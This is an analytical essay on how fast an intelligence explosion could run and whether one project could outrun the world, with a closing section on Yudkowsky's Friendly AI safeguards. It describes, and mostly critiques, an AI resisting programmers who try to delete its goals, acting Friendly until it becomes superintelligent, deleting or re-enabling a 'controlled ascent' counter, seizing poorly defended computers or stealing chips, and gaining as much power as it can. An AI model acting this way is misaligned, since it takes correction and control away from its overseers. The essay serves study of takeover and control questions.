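
AI research requires experiments, and experiments use computing power. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that computing power came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews. A million AI systems doing research would make the shortage worse in one respect, since the chips that run them can't run experiments at the same time.

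Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the objection with a standard formula from economics:

pace of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is computing power and L is research labour, both set to 1 today. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how well the two can substitute for each other. If ρ is negative and K stays fixed, the pace can never exceed 0.5^(1/ρ), however many researchers the AI adds. Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15.

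Suppose the climb from human level to superintelligence would take eight years at today's pace. The table shows how long it would take at the maximum pace, ignoring the time needed to reach that pace and assuming that ideas don't get harder to find.

| ρ | Maximum pace compared with today | Time for eight years' progress |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 4 years |
| −0.4 | 5.7 times | 17 months |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 3 months |
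| −0.15 | 102 times | 29 days |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 3 days |

To finish in a week, research would have to move about 420 times as fast as it does today, which requires ρ to be closer to zero than any of those estimates. Even at −0.1, the formula requires nearly 20 billion times as much research labour as today. If ρ is zero, there is no maximum speedup, but finishing in a week still requires about 170,000 times today's labour. Going from thousands of human researchers to millions of AI ones is roughly a thousandfold increase. With ρ between −0.2 and 0, that would speed progress up 10 to 32 times, and the eight years of progress would take three to nine months. This is only the starting pace, because the number of AI researchers would keep growing as software improved.

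Forethought gives good reasons not to trust the formula this far. The estimates come from industries where the ratio of labour to equipment varied by a factor of about two. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Eight AI researchers guessed that if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one, progress would be about six times faster. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, which leaves room for fewer experiments of nearly that size, but progress hasn't slowed. Forethought considers values between −0.2 and 0 most likely. It gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 in under a year.

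Choosing experiments more cleverly would speed up progress, but only up to a point. If one experiment in twenty leads to an improvement, an AI with perfect judgement could skip the other nineteen and progress twenty times faster. To go faster still, it would need smaller or quicker experiments. In the interviews with AI researchers, two participants thought AI would produce ideas with little trouble but have more trouble telling good ones from bad.

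Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how readily labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one of their two models it could do so readily, but in the other, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, it couldn't. The dispute is therefore largely about whether small experiments are good enough, which Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, also calls a key point of disagreement. The transformer suggests that small experiments may not be enough, since researchers testing it only on small models would have seen a modest gain.

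People who expect an intelligence explosion now mostly talk about it taking months or years. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60 percent chance that it would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects a single year to bring as much progress as the period from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to GPT-6. That is about a sixfold speed-up, far less than the 420-fold one in the example above. Chan and colleagues calculate that after a year and a half of acceleration, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks, if returns to research stayed high and nothing else got in the way.

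### Learning from the world

Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm and later studied the brain, objected that intelligence consists largely of training and experience, and that both take time. The LessWrong page *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* replies that an AI might not need outside experience, and that if it did, billions of copies could learn at once and share the results. Parallel copies would speed up learning that takes many short attempts, but they wouldn't shorten a single long attempt. An AI testing plans for a year-long project could try a thousand at once, but it would still have to wait a year for the results.

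AI research itself may need little of this slow feedback. Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) lists quick tests, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. But Patel also says that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems yet can't do a video editor's job. The process could finish in days only if skill at quickly checked tasks carried over to tasks that nobody can check quickly. Patel expects better learning methods to close this gap, since earlier methods were applied well beyond their first use, but allows a year for it.

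In the physical sciences, a very intelligent AI would still have to wait for results. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) illustrates this with simulated agents that test hypotheses. On an easy task, the superintelligent agent took 12 steps and was 1.8 times faster than an ordinary agent. On a task with many more false leads, it took 13 steps and was 7.5 times faster. Its advantage grew only because the ordinary agent slowed down, from about 22 steps to almost 100.

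Thirteen steps would take moments if each were a short calculation, but three months if each were a week-long laboratory test. The number 13 comes from the simulation's settings, and a real AI could run some tests side by side, though not when the result of one test determined what to try next. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise limits its case for faster research to the thinking part, because artificial researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data.

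### Factories and nanotechnology

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes several feedback loops in AI development, including one in software. Better chips could also speed up AI development, but new factories take years to build, so a takeoff lasting days would have to happen on existing machines. Yudkowsky's idea of an AI absorbing hundreds of times more computing power suited a small project, because other people owned most of the world's computers. A company that already has a tenth of the world's AI chips can increase its supply at most tenfold, even if its AI rents or steals all the rest.

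The AI Yudkowsky described in 2001 would use nanotechnology to gain physical power just as quickly. He argued that an AI able to predict how proteins fold into shape could order custom DNA from one commercial laboratory and have another turn it into proteins. It would have nanotechnology as soon as the laboratories delivered. In his 2006 chapter, the proteins form a crude molecular machine that builds better ones. He noted that some laboratories advertised a 72-hour turnaround and imagined the whole process taking about a week.

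Growth would be fast once the machines could copy themselves. Suppose each weighs a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, and copies itself every hour. With enough raw material and energy, 60 doublings would produce more than a tonne of them in two and a half days.

The difficulty is getting the first machine to work. A 72-hour turnaround allows two attempts in a week, so the AI would have to predict almost perfectly how new molecules behave before testing them. Critics doubt that reasoning alone can produce such predictions, because existing observations fit many hypotheses and only new experiments can distinguish between them. A fast AI could simulate the molecules instead, but it would need to know that its simulation was accurate.

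Some critics also doubted that the machines were possible. The Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that a device for placing atoms one at a time would need fingers that were too fat for the space and would stick to the atoms they held. K. Eric Drexler, who had popularized nanotechnology, replied that his designs didn't use such fingers, and that living cells already build complex molecules with molecular machinery. This reply is a good defence of the protein route in particular, but it doesn't show that anyone could get from proteins to general-purpose factories in a week.

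DeepMind's AlphaFold has since provided a partial test of the 2001 claim. In 2020 it predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods, and six years later nobody has the kind of nanotechnology Yudkowsky described. AlphaFold is a narrow program, so this is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. But it counts against his statement that the ability to solve protein folding "suffices", since designing a working machine takes much more than predicting a protein's shape.

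Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligence would be enormously powerful even without nanotechnology. Chan and colleagues are less sure that it would transform technology quickly, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation take time. So an AI could become superintelligent within days on existing computers and still depend on people for electricity and new chips for years.

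## Whether one project could outrun the rest of the world

A fast takeoff produces a single winner only if one project gets ahead and the others can't catch up. If several laboratories went through the same takeoff a few weeks apart, copying one another, AI could transform the world without any of them taking it over. Robin Hanson objected mainly to the idea that the takeoff would happen within a single project, while most critics of Yudkowsky's scenario objected to its speed.

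### The 2008 debate and its sequel

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias. They disagreed in June over how fast machines might improve, and from mid-November to mid-December they argued in dozens of posts, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. In the book that collects these posts, they agree that machine intelligence will more likely than not arrive within a century, that its effects will be almost unprecedented, and that some people should be working on how to make it friendly. They differed most on the chance that a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

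Yudkowsky and Hanson debated again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, according to LessWrong. Yudkowsky called his scenario "a brain in a box in a basement". In it, a small team, much like the AI groups of the time, combines published research with a few deep insights of its own and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. Hanson said this reminded him of Captain Nemo, who invents submarines and undersea cities with a handful of followers, and argued that in real life nobody on an island out-invents everyone else.

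Hanson's picture of the scenario hardly changed in later years. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his description of a "local" explosion, in which one AI and a small team start with resources "tiny on a global scale" and then find a big innovation in software architecture.

### What winning would take

Hanson measured an AI's capability by something like its economic output. The world has roughly ten billion people, so an AI that could overpower everyone would have to be about ten billion times as capable as one person, and it would start out far less capable than that person. He estimated that its capability would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, which takes at least 66 doublings. For that to happen in a week, its capability would have to double about every two and a half hours. Twenty deep insights that each doubled the AI's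 power would multiply it by only about a million.

Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong calculation. He argued that programmers might need years to bring an AI to the critical point. From there, it would have to improve by two to six orders of magnitude to get nanotechnology, and the rest of its growth would come after that. He added that his argument would hold as well for a takeoff lasting two years as for one lasting a week.

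Their numbers differ largely because they disagreed about what an AI would have to do to win. Outproducing humanity would take an enormous amount of growth. A hundredfold improvement might be enough if the AI only had to be first to a decisive technology, but that argument depends on such a technology existing and on the AI being able to build it quickly.

### Earlier revolutions and their winners

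Hanson's main evidence was historical. Tools often help improve other tools, but he counted only three bursts of mutual improvement that had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate for a long time: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. UberTool, the secretive company he imagined, would have to cause a fourth by itself.

Latecomers fared very differently in the first two of these revolutions. Humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Farming spread about half by farmers taking new land and half by their neighbours copying them and intermarrying with them. Industry gave Britain a large advantage for a time, but British manufacturers needed suppliers and customers elsewhere, and other countries could copy what they did.

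Hanson attributed the difference to how easily know-how spreads. A chimpanzee could not learn to talk by watching humans, but a hunter could learn to plant seeds by watching a farmer. Since AI developers can read one another's papers and hire one another's staff, he expected the next revolution to resemble the industrial revolution more than the arrival of humans.

He also listed conditions that make the best competitor's lead larger or smaller. A lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when each win makes the next one easier. It shrinks when competitors share standards or need parts from one another. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added several items, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He also mentioned an AI that seizes poorly defended computers on the internet and then defends them against other AIs. Unlike most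 good designs, which many users can share, a computer that one AI controls is no longer available to its rivals.

Katja Grace, who later studied technological jumps at AI Impacts, developed the historical argument after attending a Singularity Institute conference. To overtake everyone else, a group needs either one enormous jump or a slightly higher growth rate for a very long time. Grace thought no group would sustain faster growth for that long by chance, so this too would require an innovation that nobody else could match. In her view, no human invention had ever given one group a lead that large.

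Her best example is writing. Someone who foresaw it might have predicted that its inventor would store all the world's knowledge and become unbeatable. But secrecy slows a leader down even as it protects the lead. An inventor who kept writing secret would have had only one person's notes to read, while a community that shared it could build up a library.

This argument is weaker for AI than for writing, because a project that can copy its AI doesn't have to work alone. A million copies can write for one another, test one another's ideas and find faults in one another's tools without anyone outside the project seeing the results. But the copies may share the same blind spots, so they may contribute less than a million different people would.

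Grace also pointed out that human-level AI could be a huge advance on today's technology without arriving in one step. Like Christiano later, she expected modest self-improvement to come before dramatic self-improvement, so the whole field would already be moving fast by then. She accepted that rivals close behind wouldn't matter if an AI needed only a few days to become as productive as everyone else combined, but she had seen no good evidence that an AI could do this.

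### Cities, brains and their contents

In a 2010 post, Hanson compared minds to cities. Land around New York is enormously valuable, mostly because of who and what is already there. Cities work well by getting a great many details right, he argued, so nobody worries that brilliant planners will discover a deep theory of cities, clear a fifty-mile square, build a far better New York and use the profits to design still better cities until they own the world. At the Jane Street debate, he imagined inviting people to a better-planned city in the desert and predicted that they would stay where they were.

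Robin Hanson called the small, separable parts of a system its "content" and its most important and least separable features its "architecture". He thought AI would probably improve mainly through content, in which case a large community that pools its content would beat a loner with a clever design. He admired Lenat's Cyc project for this reason. He also thought a human baby starts with a lot of inherited information about which patterns to look for, and then learns from people who direct its attention.

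Yudkowsky answered by pointing to the size of the human genome. It holds about 750 megabytes, most of which he took to be junk, and the rest has to describe the whole body as well as the brain. He concluded that the brain's basic design can't be very complicated, even if it is hard to understand. He guessed that building an AI would take about ten more major insights, and probably not a hundred.

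The genome limits how much information a baby is born with, but an adult knows far more than that, and we can't infer from the brain's simple design how long an AI would take to learn the rest. The city comparison is flawed in the other direction, because a developer can copy a trained AI, contents included, in minutes, while nobody can copy New York. Copying could help the leading project expand quickly, but it could equally help a newcomer who steals a copy catch up without rebuilding the content piece by piece.

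### Would AIs trade what they learn?

Yudkowsky argued that AIs would find it hard to share content. Suppose two AIs see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of it and attaches further ideas to that concept, so their thoughts are in effect written in different languages. This would be a problem even for two AIs running the same code, and AI projects in 2008 used completely different designs. A programmer could download examples to train on, but not the concepts another AI had already formed.

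He thought improvements to an AI's code would be equally hard to trade, because an AI can change a part of its own mind more easily than it can adapt the change for a mind built differently. If most improvements stay where they are made, so does the growth they produce. AIs able to translate one another's improvements could already do AI research, so he expected the takeoff to start before such trade was possible.

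Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in a confusing variety of forms and then settle on a few. Early inventors tried steam cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. Researchers like novel designs because they can write papers about them, while companies have customers and good reasons to use common standards. He expected AI designs to converge and their parts to become easier to share once AI became a business.

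Modern AI has mostly gone this way. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, gives the example of image generators adapted from the same original model. Averaging the numbers inside two of these can produce a useful mixture of both. The transformer is useful for speech and images as well as text, so an improvement to it can help many projects.

But sharing doesn't prevent a large lead if the leader improves much faster than ideas spread. Suppose every discovery reaches the other laboratories after six months. If the leader's AI doubles in capability once a year, it is never more than about 1.4 times as capable as the others. If it doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable, with the same delay. Yudkowsky's argument about incompatible designs has held up poorly, but he also argued that a self-improvement loop inside one system could run faster than exchange between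 systems, and that argument doesn't require incompatible designs.

Secrecy would lengthen the delay. Hanson noted that if a takeoff lasted two years and became visible after the first, the world would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

He also doubted that a shared takeoff would be safe for people. AIs might trade improvements with one another that no human brain could use, then agree to exclude slow and unproductive humans from their legal system. Hanson thought this would be risky for the AIs, because they would depend on the same property rights and institutions to keep peace among themselves. Still, even if his economics is right and many AIs share the gains, humans could be left out.

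### An economy of copied brains

Hanson expected the first machine intelligence to be a brain emulation, a detailed computer model of a particular person's brain. He called these "bots" or "ems" and used them to show how a very fast transition could still be widely shared.

In Hanson's account of brain emulation, investors stay away while even a 1 percent chance of success costs a trillion dollars, because too many clever people make foolish promises. Once that cost falls below a billion, dozens of groups try, and most fail. The first working emulation is expensive to run, and news of it attracts huge investment to competing groups. Hanson couldn't think of many ways to emulate a brain, so he doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The first group to succeed might not be the first to sell emulations or the first to make them cheap. As firms replaced human workers with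 emulations, the world economy might start to double every month or so instead of every sixteen years.

Shulman argued in the comments that the same technology would lead to a single winner. The first project could scan a few experts who shared its aims and run millions of copies of them. The copies would at first agree about everything, whereas the thousands of people who already had the right skills were divided among many employers. They could buy up much of the world's computing power, run faster than people, and use the extra time to make emulation cheaper. A government might go further by choosing loyal people to scan, testing their copies exhaustively, and regularly restoring the copies from saved versions so that their values didn't drift.

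Hanson answered that companies would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that few such people would be pathologically loyal. He noted that twins fight and committed ideologues split into factions. Shulman thought no president who understood the stakes would leave the technology to a company.

Shulman's version relies only on copying, speed and control, not on a brilliant new architecture or an AI that rewrites its own code. That makes it harder to dismiss with evidence that AI improves through many small steps. If the leader's workers think a thousand times faster than people, a one-year lead lets them do a thousand years of thinking before the second group starts.

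### Ideas tested on the past

A dispute about method lay behind these arguments. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had invented, chiefly "optimization", the ability of a mind or of evolution to hit small targets among a vast number of possibilities. Economists had spent decades checking their concepts against data. Hanson's rule was to test ideas on familiar cases first and apply them to remote ones only if they worked.

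Yudkowsky had written that progress entered a new epoch when an innovation changed the process of improvement itself, as sex did for evolution and science did for humans. Hanson took this to predict that the largest accelerations in history would coincide with such changes, and he found a poor match. The arrival of humans, farming and industry had changed growth rates by similar amounts, though on Yudkowsky's view the arrival of humans should have changed them much more. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few farmers could read, and farming more plausibly led to writing than the reverse.

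Yudkowsky said he had never meant his theory to predict growth rates. He was interested in how quickly evolution or a society finds better designs, and a better design needn't increase a population. If wolves become better hunters, for example, there may eventually be fewer of them, because the rabbits run out. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it also means that past growth can't count as evidence for it.

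He also thought Hanson's models left out the most important difference, which was speed of thought. In one of them, computers became cheaper workers but never thought faster, and he didn't think extra researchers could make up for that. Hanson replied that a simple model has to start with a single quantity of labour, and that economists could add speed later. Hanson was also less certain of his own trends than the argument sometimes implied. He gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the historical series of growth rates would not continue roughly as before.

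Hanson was right that an untested theory deserves little confidence, and much of Yudkowsky's case depended on one. But the economic record contains only three transitions, and human brains did the inventing in all of them, so it can't show what happens when the inventors become faster and easier to copy.

### AlphaGo Zero

The two returned to the argument in October 2017, after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. Earlier versions of AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, had used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and had started by learning from expert human games. AlphaGo Zero used one network for both and no human games. It played against itself, searched ahead for better moves and adjusted the network towards what it found. After three days it was better than any human, and it became the strongest version up to then. It ran on four of Google's specialized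 AI chips.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The program improved after DeepMind discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, which seemed to count against the view that content matters more than architecture. A single company had also pulled ahead with a simpler design, without buying specialized parts from a large network of suppliers. And in about two years, computer Go had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to far beyond human ability, without any AI redesigning itself. He admitted he would have lost money betting against progress that fast.

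Yudkowsky recognized that Go is a closed game in which a program can generate its own experience. But humans could also play as many games as they liked, and in centuries they had learned less than AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. If Hanson now believed that the wider world contained facts no AI could learn quickly, Yudkowsky wanted him to write that assumption down so that people could watch for evidence against it.

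Hanson answered that he had never denied the value of simple tools. Computer scientists already had superhuman methods for sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and keeping the combination working is usually the hard part. His claim was about a system that could do as wide a range of tasks as the world economy. Better evidence would come from examining how complicated the strongest broad systems were.

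Language models have since become that kind of system, and both men can find some support in them. In a later comment on *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of it also applied to OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, where a very simple design with a lot of computing power beat all sorts of specialized programs. That fits Yudkowsky's view of architecture. But these models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which is the inherited content Hanson said an AI would need, and their basic design was public. AlphaGo Zero showed that a simple program could quickly surpass human knowledge in one game, but it was much weaker evidence that a program's owner could outgrow the rest of the world.

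### The gaps in 2026

The leading AI companies are close in capability. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, ranked Astra second overall, behind Fable.

Even open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis scores to estimate that the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap varies by skill. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

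These figures fit Hanson's view, in which advances leak between projects, far better than the idea of one AI in a basement overtaking the world. No small, unnoticed team has passed everyone else, and an advance at one company usually shows up at others within months.

The advantage a three-month lead gives depends on how fast software improves, which makes today's short leads weaker evidence about a takeoff. A company with a tenth of the world's AI chips would need software that gets nine times as much work out of each chip to match all its rivals together. If software efficiency triples each year, that requires a lead of two years. If it rises tenfold each year, as the higher estimates of recent progress suggest, the company needs a lead of about eleven and a half months. Today's leads are much too short in both cases.

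If automated research made software improve ten times as fast, the two leads would shrink to about ten weeks and five weeks. Tenfold is the low end of the speed-up that Forethought's preferred assumptions gave for a thousandfold increase in researchers. At that speed, a company three months ahead would have more effective computing power than the rest of the world combined, even if every rival automated its own research three months later and never fell further behind.

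This alone would not let the company take over the world. Its rivals would still have most of the chips, and governments would have armies and the power to cut off its electricity. But the calculation shows how a small gap could become decisive even if ideas took just as long to spread as before.

The delay could change as well. The published comparisons cover models that people can use, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones that they haven't released. Rivals can now study a new model as soon as it goes on sale, and can even train their own models on its answers. They couldn't do this if a company kept its best AI system for research to itself, much as UberTool planned to do with its tools. The company would also need fewer human researchers, who now take ideas with them when they change jobs. But its rivals would have capable AIs of their own, which might work out from a few hints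 what the leader had done. A rival that stole the model could also wipe out most of the lead in a day.

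## What the assumption did to the design of Friendly AI

If an AI could go from human level to superintelligence in an afternoon, and no other project could stop it, its programmers would have to deal with every problem beforehand. *Creating Friendly AI* devotes most of its design to the resulting requirements. The AI's goals must survive as it rewrites itself, and it must be able to repair its programmers' mistakes without their help. The first version to surpass people must work, because nobody would get to build another.

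### Goals that survive rewriting

Since a self-rewriting AI could delete any rule imposed on it, Yudkowsky rejected fixed rules, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and looked for safeguards that the AI would want to keep. He compared them to a fast sorting algorithm. If somebody replaced it with a slow one, an AI that wanted to think efficiently would restore the fast one, reinventing it if necessary. Likewise, an AI that understood why hiding its thoughts from its programmers was dangerous would rebuild a missing safeguard against doing so. But if a programmer added a craving for ice cream, it wouldn't last, because the AI would have no reason to keep it.

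*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) argues that an AI with good goals would refuse to change them, just as Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill people, would refuse a pill that would make him want to. The argument assumes that the AI can predict what each change to its code would do. This is demanding because the AI might have to make a million changes in a row without a single catastrophe. In the blog post *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee that the AI's goals would survive a billion changes.

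If each of a million changes has a one-in-a-million chance of permanently ruining the AI's goals, the AI has only a 37 percent chance of getting through all of them with its goals intact. For a 99 percent chance, the risk per change has to be about one in 100 million. Nobody could establish such a low rate by testing a few thousand changes, which is a good reason to want something closer to a mathematical proof.

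Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, objected that under Gödel's theorem, any consistent formal system leaves some truths unprovable, and that an AI based on such a system would probably be less capable than people. The theorem doesn't rule out proving a particular property of a particular program. But it does mean that such a system can't in general prove that its own proofs are trustworthy, so an AI that relied on proof would struggle to approve a successor that reasoned the same way.

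### Mistakes the AI can repair

An AI that protects its goals will also protect the wrong ones. Suppose it has three goals and its programmers want to delete one. The AI predicts that its future self would pursue only two of its current goals, so it stops the programmers. Yudkowsky's solution was to store the goals as the AI's best guesses about what Friendliness requires. A correction from the programmers then counts as evidence, as a new thermometer reading does about the temperature, and the AI has no reason to resist it.

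He wanted the AI to regard its own code in the same way, as the work of fallible people who had meant something by it. If a programmer mistyped a command, the AI should work out what she had meant. If she had reasoned badly about ethics, it should eventually find that mistake too. The AI could then repair errors that its makers never noticed, as long as they had got this basic attitude right.

Correctable goals aren't enough if the AI acts faster than people can correct it. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of him. In one version, the AI accepts his correction, but only after converting the American Midwest. In a better version, it reasons that a ten-second delay does little harm compared with destroying the Midwest by mistake, so it asks him first.

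Eventually the AI would understand people well enough to anticipate whatever its programmers might tell it, and would have nothing to learn by asking. Yudkowsky called this point the "Bayesian Boundary". Beyond it, the AI was supposed to follow the advice its programmers would have given for good reasons, without waiting to hear it. In a hard takeoff, an AI might reach this point within hours, which would leave its programmers very little time to find out if it had misunderstood them.

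### Tests before the launch

Tests for known problems wouldn't show whether an AI could handle unexpected ones. Yudkowsky's remedy was the "wisdom tournament", in which the AI works out how it would behave with faulty hardware, false information or even an instinct to kill. The AI only simulates this altered version of itself, because he thought it "vastly unsafe" to run it directly. If the simulated version stays Friendly, the real one is more likely to survive a mistake that nobody foresaw.

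He also considered a flight recorder, a tamper-proof record of everything that goes into the AI. Programmers could use it to reconstruct the AI's exact state at any past moment. An AI whose goals had gone wrong might decide to act Friendly until it was superintelligent. It could hide that plan from the tools its programmers had at the time, but the recorder would preserve the moment it first had the idea, and better tools might find it later.

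Fully checking a three-year-old project might take another three years, and Yudkowsky expected that only very well-funded projects could afford the recorder. In a cheaper version, the AI would write readable summaries of its thoughts to a log that it couldn't alter. Both versions are more useful in a slow takeoff, because if takeoff lasted only an afternoon, researchers might have the evidence but be unable to act on it.

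### Controlled ascent

Lenat took no precautions when he switched on Eurisko. Physicists in the Manhattan Project had at least calculated whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but as far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had considered Eurisko a risk. He thought any self-improving program should have, at a minimum, a safeguard he called "controlled ascent", in which the AI slows down and asks for directions if it suddenly starts improving much faster than usual.

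In Yudkowsky's example, a primitive system normally makes about 1,000 improvements a day, such as new rules of thumb, better settings or discoveries. The simplest safeguard shuts the system down if it makes 50,000 improvements within 24 hours. Yudkowsky preferred to count improvements since a programmer last pressed a button to approve the system's progress. The table shows when each step would come at the normal rate and at an invented rate of 1,000 improvements a second.

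| Improvements since the last approval | What happens | At 1,000 a day | At 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | The programmers get an early warning | Day 10 | 10 seconds |
| 50,000 | The AI stops trying to improve itself but stays on, and calls the programmers | Day 50 | 50 seconds |
| 51,000 | It saves its state and shuts down | Day 51 | 51 seconds |
| 51,050 | A backup shuts it down, in a version for more advanced AIs | About an hour later | 51.05 seconds |

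The gap between 50,000 and 51,000 allows for improvements that come from automatic learning after the AI has stopped trying to improve. The programmers could take a two-week holiday without triggering a pause, because the system would normally make only 14,000 improvements in that time.

The program checks the counter after every improvement, which takes almost no computing power. At 1,000 improvements a second, an AI would make 3.6 million in an hour. If the program checked only once an hour, the AI might therefore go millions of improvements past the limit between checks.

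The counter measures the number of improvements but not their quality, so a major new way of learning and a slight change to a setting each add one to the count. An AI that became generally intelligent within its first 50,000 improvements would never trigger the pause.

The approval button also doesn't require careful review. One person reviewing 1,000 improvements in an eight-hour day would have 29 seconds for each. Yudkowsky didn't require even that much, since pressing the button could simply mean that the programmers had been watching and the AI "still looked OK". This may be the bigger problem in a slow takeoff, because if the programmers press the button every evening, the count never gets near 50,000, even if the changes are gradually making the AI worse.

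Yudkowsky called the counter a "makeshift safeguard". The AI might take it for a bug and delete it, or notice that self-improvement had been off for eight hours and turn it back on. Stopping the AI also wouldn't make it safe, because the programmers would have to do all the Friendliness work they hadn't done earlier before they restarted it. He still recommended the counter because it was easy to build and would also catch ordinary accidents at three in the morning.

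A more advanced AI would need a reason to stop, such as the risk that growing too far without guidance might make it unFriendly. In Yudkowsky's illustration, the AI values further growth at +1,000 until it has made 50,000 unreviewed improvements, then at −100, so it prefers to wait. After 51,000 the value falls to −10,000 and the AI shuts down. The backup at 51,050 is ordinary code, which works better if the AI doesn't know about it. Yudkowsky allowed such hidden code only if the AI, on finding it later, would agree that its younger self had been unreliable enough to need it.

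He wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during a controlled ascent, and he expected the time available to depend on how the public would react. If a project was in the middle of a hard takeoff, he wanted it to call the adviser on Friendliness whom the Singularity Institute hoped to hire, and the adviser to tell nobody else, including him. Secrecy makes some sense in an emergency that lasts one night, but over several years it would shut out people who could find mistakes or object to the whole project.

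### The Transition Guide

The Transition Guide was Yudkowsky's name for the AI he hoped would result. It could affect the world in ways no group of people could, so it would have to decide how much of the future it ought to control. Yudkowsky thought it should probably get as much intelligence and physical power as it could, as fast as it could. He made this conditional on his belief that people abuse power because they evolved to, and that a designed mind needn't have that tendency. If he was wrong, the AI would have to decide differently.

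He expected the Guide to create or become a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for all the matter in human space. The Sysop would stop anyone from harming another person without consent and otherwise leave people free. He argued that if every new AI founded its own society, one of them would sooner or later be an aggressor. If each AI had a 1 percent chance of being an aggressor, for example, there would be a 63 percent chance of at least one among 100 AIs.

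A single aggressor is fatal only if it can defeat everyone else. Yudkowsky accepted that defence might be stronger than attack, but argued that a cruel society could then torture its members without any outsider being able to stop it. Both arguments work just as well if the AIs take twenty years to become superintelligent. A slow takeoff therefore wouldn't remove his reason for wanting one system in charge, although it might give people time to find a better arrangement.

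### One launch on everyone's behalf

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* would have this one system act on humanity's behalf. Yudkowsky introduced the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. A Friendly AI would make this kind of correction for everyone at once, and on much harder questions, such as what sort of AI people would want if they understood the choice.

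Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting procedure, which could replace itself if people would want something else once their wishes were corrected. He wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes were too confused to predict, a young AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. He was still changing the plan as he wrote it, and he warned that he might scrap it in 2005.

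The programmers act once, and before the launch they can cancel it or appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. They can't adjust the outcome to suit themselves, because Yudkowsky regarded that as taking over the world. He wrote, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If they cancel, they can try a different procedure, but he thought they should get about three attempts in all.

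Because the launch could not be undone, Yudkowsky chose the starting procedure that would leave the most options open. He rejected an AI that gave each person a separate wish, because separate individuals would have no way to change the rules between them if the programmers got those rules wrong. If the AI started from humanity's combined wishes, people could still choose individual independence later.

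Yudkowsky wrote that cancelling would leave humanity "no worse off than before". Hibbard pointed out that cancelling wouldn't prevent other groups from building a superintelligence by other methods. The off switch protects the world from a single project, so the programmers can safely use it only if they have a long lead or some way to restrain their rivals.

### Hibbard's teachers and regulators

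Hibbard wanted the political process to provide that restraint. He listed Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government as competitors with far more money than the Singularity Institute. If the institute got ahead, he expected the US government to take over its work. As a precedent, he cited George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who filed a patent application for an encryption device in 1977. According to Hibbard, the government threatened Davida with prison if he continued the work or publicized it. The government might not have time to step in during a takeoff that lasted an afternoon, but it would have time during the years of work beforehand.

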